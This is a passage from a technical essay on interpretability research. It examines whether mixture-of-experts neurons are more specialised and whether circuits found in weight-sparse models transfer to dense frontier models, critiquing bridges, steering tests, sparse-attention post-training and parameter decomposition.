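Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the idea on 12 language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, they trained classifiers to detect the concept using 1 to 64 neurons. They compared the best result from any layer of a dense model with the best from any expert in an MoE model. The MoE models did better, especially with a single neuron, and models with sparser routing did better still. OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. These two models belong to the same family, but they differ in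 more than routing.

The test may favour MoE models. Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, then kept only the tokens that the router sent to the expert. Their measure, F1, combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. If 95% of an expert's remaining tokens are positive, labelling every token positive gives an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Unless the classes were rebalanced, some of the MoE models' advantage may come from the router rather than the neurons.

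Choosing the best expert also inflates the score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, of which 78 would be used for testing. If the classifiers for all 128 experts in a layer had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score about 92% by chance. Sparser routing means more experts and fewer tokens for each, so this effect could also produce some of the reported trend. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the trend it explains.

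Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts from the texts each expert affected most. One expert in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iran's administrative geography. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 when another model used them to recognise new examples. An expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the expected word on prompts written to match its description. The router didn't select it for 80% of prompts written for other experts.

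Studies of routing are less encouraging. *RouterInterp* (2026) concludes that routing is "highly polysemantic", because the features most associated with one expert often cover unrelated concepts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined six MoE models and found that the separation between experts was about as large as the variation within one, which doesn't suggest a clean division of labour. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that experts specialise, but that nothing in ordinary training makes their specialities match human categories.

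These results may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues described each expert using the texts where it had the most effect, while *RouterInterp* considers the wider range of features that send tokens to an expert. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in individual neurons, which are easiest to interpret at their strongest activations. An expert could have one clear speciality and many minor functions, and its neurons could be more specialised than the expert as a whole.

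Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test offers separate evidence that neurons in MoE models are narrower. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE model, the best neuron responded to the right two-word phrase 20% of the time, compared with almost never in the dense models. They suggest this is because MoE models have many more neurons. If so, a dense model with as many neurons might do equally well, and sparse routing would matter mainly because it makes it practical to have so many.

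## Carrying circuit findings from sparse models to dense frontier models

A circuit found in a weight-sparse model explains that model. To apply the finding to a frontier model, a researcher has to infer, roughly, that because the sparse model does a task by algorithm A, a dense model that does the same task also uses A. This inference needs further evidence, because different algorithms can give the same answers.

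### What the inference needs

A model with the quote-closing circuit, here called the copying model, keeps the type of quotation mark at the opening mark until an attention head copies it to the end of the string. A relay model could instead pass the type from token to token, so that every token inside the string carries it, and read it from the last one. Both models would close ordinary strings correctly.

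An intervention can distinguish the copying model from the relay model. If a researcher changes the quote type stored at the opening mark from double to single just before the final attention layer, the copying model closes the string with a single mark. The relay model still uses a double mark because the last token already has the original type. The two models may also fail on different inputs. Extra quotation marks inside the string might cause the copying model's attention head to attend to the wrong mark, while a very long string might weaken the relayed signal.

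The inference therefore holds only if the dense model behaves like the sparse one on all the inputs the claim covers, including unusual ones. The dense model must also compute the same intermediate variables, such as the quote type, and respond the same way when someone edits them.

Finding a variable in the dense model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests this in a transformer trained on an algorithmic task. Swapping in activations from other examples ruled out one natural account of the task, in which part of the network combines two inputs and sends the result to the positions that produce the answer. That part sent no such result that affected the answer.

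The more detailed A is, the more has to match. Many models could copy the quote type from the opening mark, but probably few do it using two neurons in the first layer and one attention head in a later one.

### Shared mistakes

The best behavioural evidence for transfer comes from the bracket-counting circuit, which estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket detector's output over the context. Gao and colleagues inferred from this circuit that long nested lists should cause errors in the sparse model, and found that they also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. This counts as a prediction about the dense models because the researchers designed the attack without looking inside them.

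However, more than one mechanism would fail this way. If m of the n tokens are opening brackets, a head that attends equally to every token produces m/n. A head that gives each bracket w times as much attention as any other token produces

wm / (wm + n − m)

This also depends only on the share of tokens that are brackets. With w = 20, the value is 0.51 for both 1 bracket among 20 tokens and 2 among 40, but 0.69 for 2 among 20. Both heads would therefore give a long nested list the same value as a short flat one. The attack supports the claim that dense models estimate depth from the share of brackets, but not the more specific claim that they average evenly.

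Dense models might also fail simply because they saw few long nested lists in training. Testing dense models for the circuit's other predicted mistake would help to rule this out. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment makes the sparse model close a flat list twice, and difficulty with long lists wouldn't explain that error. Gao and colleagues report that the long-list attack transfers to dense models, but they give no such result for the unmatched bracket.

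Gao and colleagues' other behavioural evidence is that sparse and dense models tend to have high loss on the same tokens. They call this preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model behave somewhat similarly, which is about as much as it can support. Suppose each token's loss is the sum of a difficulty that all models share, with a variance of 9, and a part specific to each model, with a variance of 1. The losses of any two models will then have a correlation of 0.9, even if their algorithms have nothing in common. A more informative test would be to subtract each token's average loss across many different models and check whether the remaining errors still agree.

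### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly, by training a new weight-sparse model to correspond layer by layer to a dense model that was already trained. They placed bridges between the two models, one before each attention block and one before each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder, which does the reverse. The encoder is a linear map followed by a top-k rule. A bridge is therefore much like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels.

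The sparse model and the bridges learn together from several losses:

- The sparse model has to predict code, as in its normal training.
- Each encoder has to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and each decoder has to do the opposite.
- Hybrid runs have to give the same predictions as the dense model. A hybrid run starts in one model, crosses a bridge partway through and finishes in the other.

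Ideally, the hybrid runs would cover every combination of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 combinations, only 14 of which switch between the sparse and dense models exactly once. Gao and colleagues trained only on runs with a single switch, which they describe as a first-order approximation to the full set.

To test the bridges, they chose a node in the sparse model's circuit that seemed to encode a useful property. They recorded its activation a on the actual prompt and its activation a′ on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. At each token, they then added

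s × (a′ − a) × r

to the dense model's activations, where r is the direction that the bridge assigns to the node, after a correction for scale, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

They ran two such tests on one four-layer dense model, each with its own bridged sparse model. In the first, they edited a channel at the input to the final attention layer. This channel distinguishes single from double quotation marks. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the edit steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing it with a single quotation mark. In the second test, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". They edited a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". Editing it on a "return True" line made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe this as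 consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation.

The dense model's weights never changed, so its responses are evidence about an ordinary network. The quote result also fits the copying model better than the relay model, as long as the edit acts mainly at the opening mark. The result for colons may be weaker because the dense model stores the type of line in more than one place, because it had already passed some of the information to the last token, or because the bridge captured only part of the right direction.

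### Matching or translating

Success in these tests could mean that the sparse model performs the same computation as the dense model, or only that the bridges translate well between two different computations.

The training gives some reason to expect the two models' methods to match. Their activations have to match, through the bridges, before every block, so the methods can differ only within a single attention block or MLP. For example, the sparse model could not compute the quote type three layers later than the dense model without increasing one of the losses.

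But a steering test checks whether the two models share a variable, not whether they share a circuit. If the dense model represents the quote type as a direction, a linear decoder can learn that direction, and pushing activations along it will probably change the dense model's output regardless of how the sparse model uses its own copy. Researchers can often find such a direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on single-quoted strings from those on double-quoted ones. They should compare an edit made through the bridge with the simpler edit along this direction.

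A stronger test would use the connections in the sparse circuit, where one neuron marks where the string begins and another carries the quote type. Editing the quote type through the bridge should change which quotation mark the dense model chooses, whereas removing the location signal should leave it unable to choose. If both edits had these effects, that would be evidence that the dense model uses the two variables in the same way as the sparse circuit.

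The whiteboard circuits also come from sparse models trained without bridges. Gao and colleagues say the bridged model's quote circuit qualitatively resembles the one they drew. Any claim about the dense model that is based on the drawing therefore depends on both that resemblance and the bridges.

### Evidence that the algorithms differ

Even a simplified model made directly from the original can mislead. Dan Friedman and others, cited by Gao and colleagues, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions imitated the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds, where sometimes only the original succeeded and sometimes only the simplified version did. There is even less reason to expect a separately trained sparse model to match a dense one on unusual inputs.

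Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention connections. Both predicted the sums correctly, but they seem to work differently. The sparse model first attended to the digits it had to add, then attended to the carry only when there was one. The ordinary model spread information about each digit across all positions. Generalizing from the sparse model, which seems to add the way children learn to at school, would give a poor description of the ordinary model's attention. The attention patterns alone can't rule out that the ordinary model computes the same carry in a less visible form.

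Sheng and Fu also compared circuits from their dense and 75% weight-sparse models. They grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they join and by their role in simpler versions of the task. The overlap between the two models' ten most important groups was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.155 for a random baseline. In a separate analysis of individual weights, which had no tied scores, the overlap between the models' ten most important attention heads was 0.006, against 0.005 for random choice.

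The result for individual heads is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it seems, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Two models, each with 1,024 heads, could use the same algorithm and still have no important heads with the same number. The comparison of grouped connections largely avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of a difference. But it is coarse, and at other levels of sparsity the overlap was above the random baseline.

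Sheng and Fu inspected two examples more closely and found that the dense and sparse circuits followed the same general path through different components. One attention step selected and copied information, and later MLPs turned it into an answer. This is some support for transfer at a coarse level, though any transformer would probably follow such a path on most tasks that involve retrieving something from earlier text.

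Networks of the same kind can agree closely at that level. In the algorithmic task of *Represented Is Not Computed*, the circuits of three independently trained transformers used 18 routes between positions in total, and all three shared 17 of them. But those networks differed only in their random seeds, and the circuit search favoured circuits with few routes.

A sparse model may use more than one algorithm for the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines a dense and a sparse model released by Gao and colleagues, matched as closely as possible for loss. The sparse model has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, but its circuits for the same task still overlapped little when the prompts followed different templates. The same was true of a version that also limited activations. A claim about how the sparse model does a task may therefore hold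 for only one prompt template, which limits what researchers can carry over to a dense model.

### Starting from the dense model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with the dense model they want to explain. Three recent methods do this and change the model to different degrees.

| Method | What changes | Largest model tested | Reported closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
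| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Products of two sparse matrices replace weight matrices | 27 billion parameters, one matrix only | Small rise in loss for one matrix; larger errors when replacing all of them |
| Sparse-attention post-training | Further training removes most attention connections | 7 billion parameters | Target loss 0.02 to 0.04 above the original |
| Parameter decomposition | Nothing; the method divides the weights into parts | 67 million parameters | Exact with every part switched on |

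Sparse Weight Decomposition approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB, and normally chooses A and B to reproduce W's outputs on a sample of real activations. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no data and reproduces W itself. When A and B together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the version without data was closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.37 compared with 0.42, but it was worse at preserving the model's predictions.

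Errors also build up as more matrices are replaced. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. They then fine-tuned the nonzero values without adding connections, and the loss fell to 3.44. A GPT-2 trained with weight sparsity from the start, with about as many nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text.

That is a large reduction, but the fine-tuning rewarded accurate prediction of text, not agreement with the original GPT-2, so the repaired model could have lowered its loss by computing some things differently. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the replacement it came from, so a high score doesn't show that the original model uses the circuit. They acknowledge that a low average error can't guarantee agreement on every input, and that different settings may produce different units.

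They did try one edit on the original weights. They took the direction that one of their units reads from the prompt "The opposite of up is" and used it to make the original GPT-2 favour "down" over "left". The edit widened the gap between the two words' scores by 0.216 and had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. It disturbed those prompts less than a random unit's edit with a similar effect on the target. An edit based on the prompt's own activations worked better still, so the unit was useful but not the best available guide to what the model was reading.

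Draye and colleagues change the model itself. They give each attention connection a gate that is either open or closed. The same comparison between tokens determines both the strength of attention and the chance that the gate is open. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target, and it strengthens the penalty on open gates until performance starts to suffer. An additional loss encourages each model to keep its original predictions. They set the target at 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with an original loss of 3.48, and at 2.29 for the larger OLMo-7B, compared with 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets.

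In the sparse version of GPT-2, 0.22% of connections stayed active, or fewer than ten per head on the 64-token sequences used. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer connections than the original's.

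The result is still a new model, so its circuits may not carry over to the original, as with any other sparse model. The two addition models show that transformers can give the same answers with very different patterns of attention, so the sparser model may compute its answers differently even if its loss is nearly unchanged. A developer who can accept the slightly higher loss can avoid this problem by using the sparser model in place of the original, so that the circuits describe the model people run. Weight-sparse models take far too much compute to be used this way.

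Parameter decomposition analyses a model without changing it. Braun and colleagues used an adversarial ablation test to reject the six-part circuit for "The princess lost". Their method divides each weight matrix into simple parts and a remainder that add up exactly to the original. A second network predicts which parts matter for each token. Training penalises the number of parts predicted to matter and requires the model's output to stay intact when an adversary switches off any combination of the others.

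This makes faithfulness part of the method's training to a greater extent than in the other approaches here. The method also handles attention layers, where it finds parts that span several heads. But sparsity pressure still shapes the description, because the method is trained to explain each output with as few parts as possible. A strong enough adversary can also still make the predictions diverge.

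In their post on parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues describe the method as more or less ready for the scale of models people care about. When Yan and colleagues later applied the original version to a single matrix in GPT-2, it stopped improving before its loss was close enough to the dense model's for a fair comparison of circuits. This suggests caution, but Yan and colleagues were testing a competing method on a narrower problem than it was designed for, so better tuning might change the result.

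### The gap in scale

None of the weight-sparse models comes close to a frontier model. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, both to train and to run. At that rate, if a dense model took a month to train, a sparse one would take 8 to 83 years on the same hardware.

Sparse models are inefficient partly because of how chips work. Modern graphics processors have fast circuits for multiplying large blocks of neighbouring numbers, but when the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, these circuits mostly multiply zeros. The alternative is to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which on Nvidia's H100 have about a sixteenth of the throughput. A chip designed for sparse models would still need extra wiring to connect any weight to any input, so Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

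Training is also inefficient, because the network starts out dense, the optimiser keeps track of every possible connection throughout, and many neurons die. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce some of these inefficiencies, but not enough to compete with dense training. In the post announcing the paper, they say it is unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train frontier models directly. They mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

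Such a model could supply a catalogue of common circuit patterns to look for in frontier models. This depends on different transformers learning the same patterns, which Gao and colleagues call plausible, citing the agreement about hard tokens as preliminary evidence. Even if the patterns differ, the catalogue would provide hypotheses to test in frontier models, and it would be risky only if researchers treated a resemblance to a catalogued pattern as confirmation.

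To save computing power, Gao and colleagues also propose training a separate, bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The warning from Friedman and others applies strongly here, because a sparse model trained on a narrow range of text may match the frontier model within that range but differ elsewhere. A developer worried about deception most needs to know about situations they didn't anticipate.

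The tasks are also very simple. Choosing between two closing brackets has a known answer and an obvious intermediate variable, but nobody knows the right intermediate variables for writing a proof or planning a long piece of software. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method works well, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. OpenAI says its findings don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

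Sparse models might still help researchers understand dense models even if the two share no algorithms. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use sparse models to develop methods for explaining individual weights, which researchers could apply to dense models once someone finds a suitable way to divide those models into parts.

### Frontier circuits are sparse descriptions too

Comparing sparse-model circuits with published circuits from frontier models is a limited test of transfer. Gao and colleagues note that researchers obtained the published circuits by using cross-layer transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs with sparse imitations. These circuits also leave the attention patterns largely unexplained and usually describe one prompt at a time.

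Agreement between the two kinds of circuit is therefore agreement between two sparse descriptions. For example, Draye and colleagues traced how their sparse-attention GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is". Attention carried information from "large" directly to the answer's position, consistent with an earlier analysis by Anthropic researchers. Both analyses used features from transcoders, which could explain part of the agreement.

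Korznikov and colleagues tested how well transcoders and SAEs recover known neurons. They fitted a transcoder to a layer of their Sparse Transformer, whose neurons they already knew to be sparse and mostly readable, and gave it the correct numbers of total and active latents. The output direction of a true neuron had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the closest latent, compared with 0.47 for an SAE fitted to the same layer. The transcoder recovered much but not all of the structure, even though the conditions were far more favourable than in any frontier model.

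Researchers could use the dense copy of that layer, trained to imitate the sparse one, for a similar check on bridges. They could train a new bridged sparse model on the dense copy and see whether it recovers the original sparse neurons. If the new model learned a different set that worked equally well, this would show that bridges can translate between two models without revealing how the dense one came to compute what it does.
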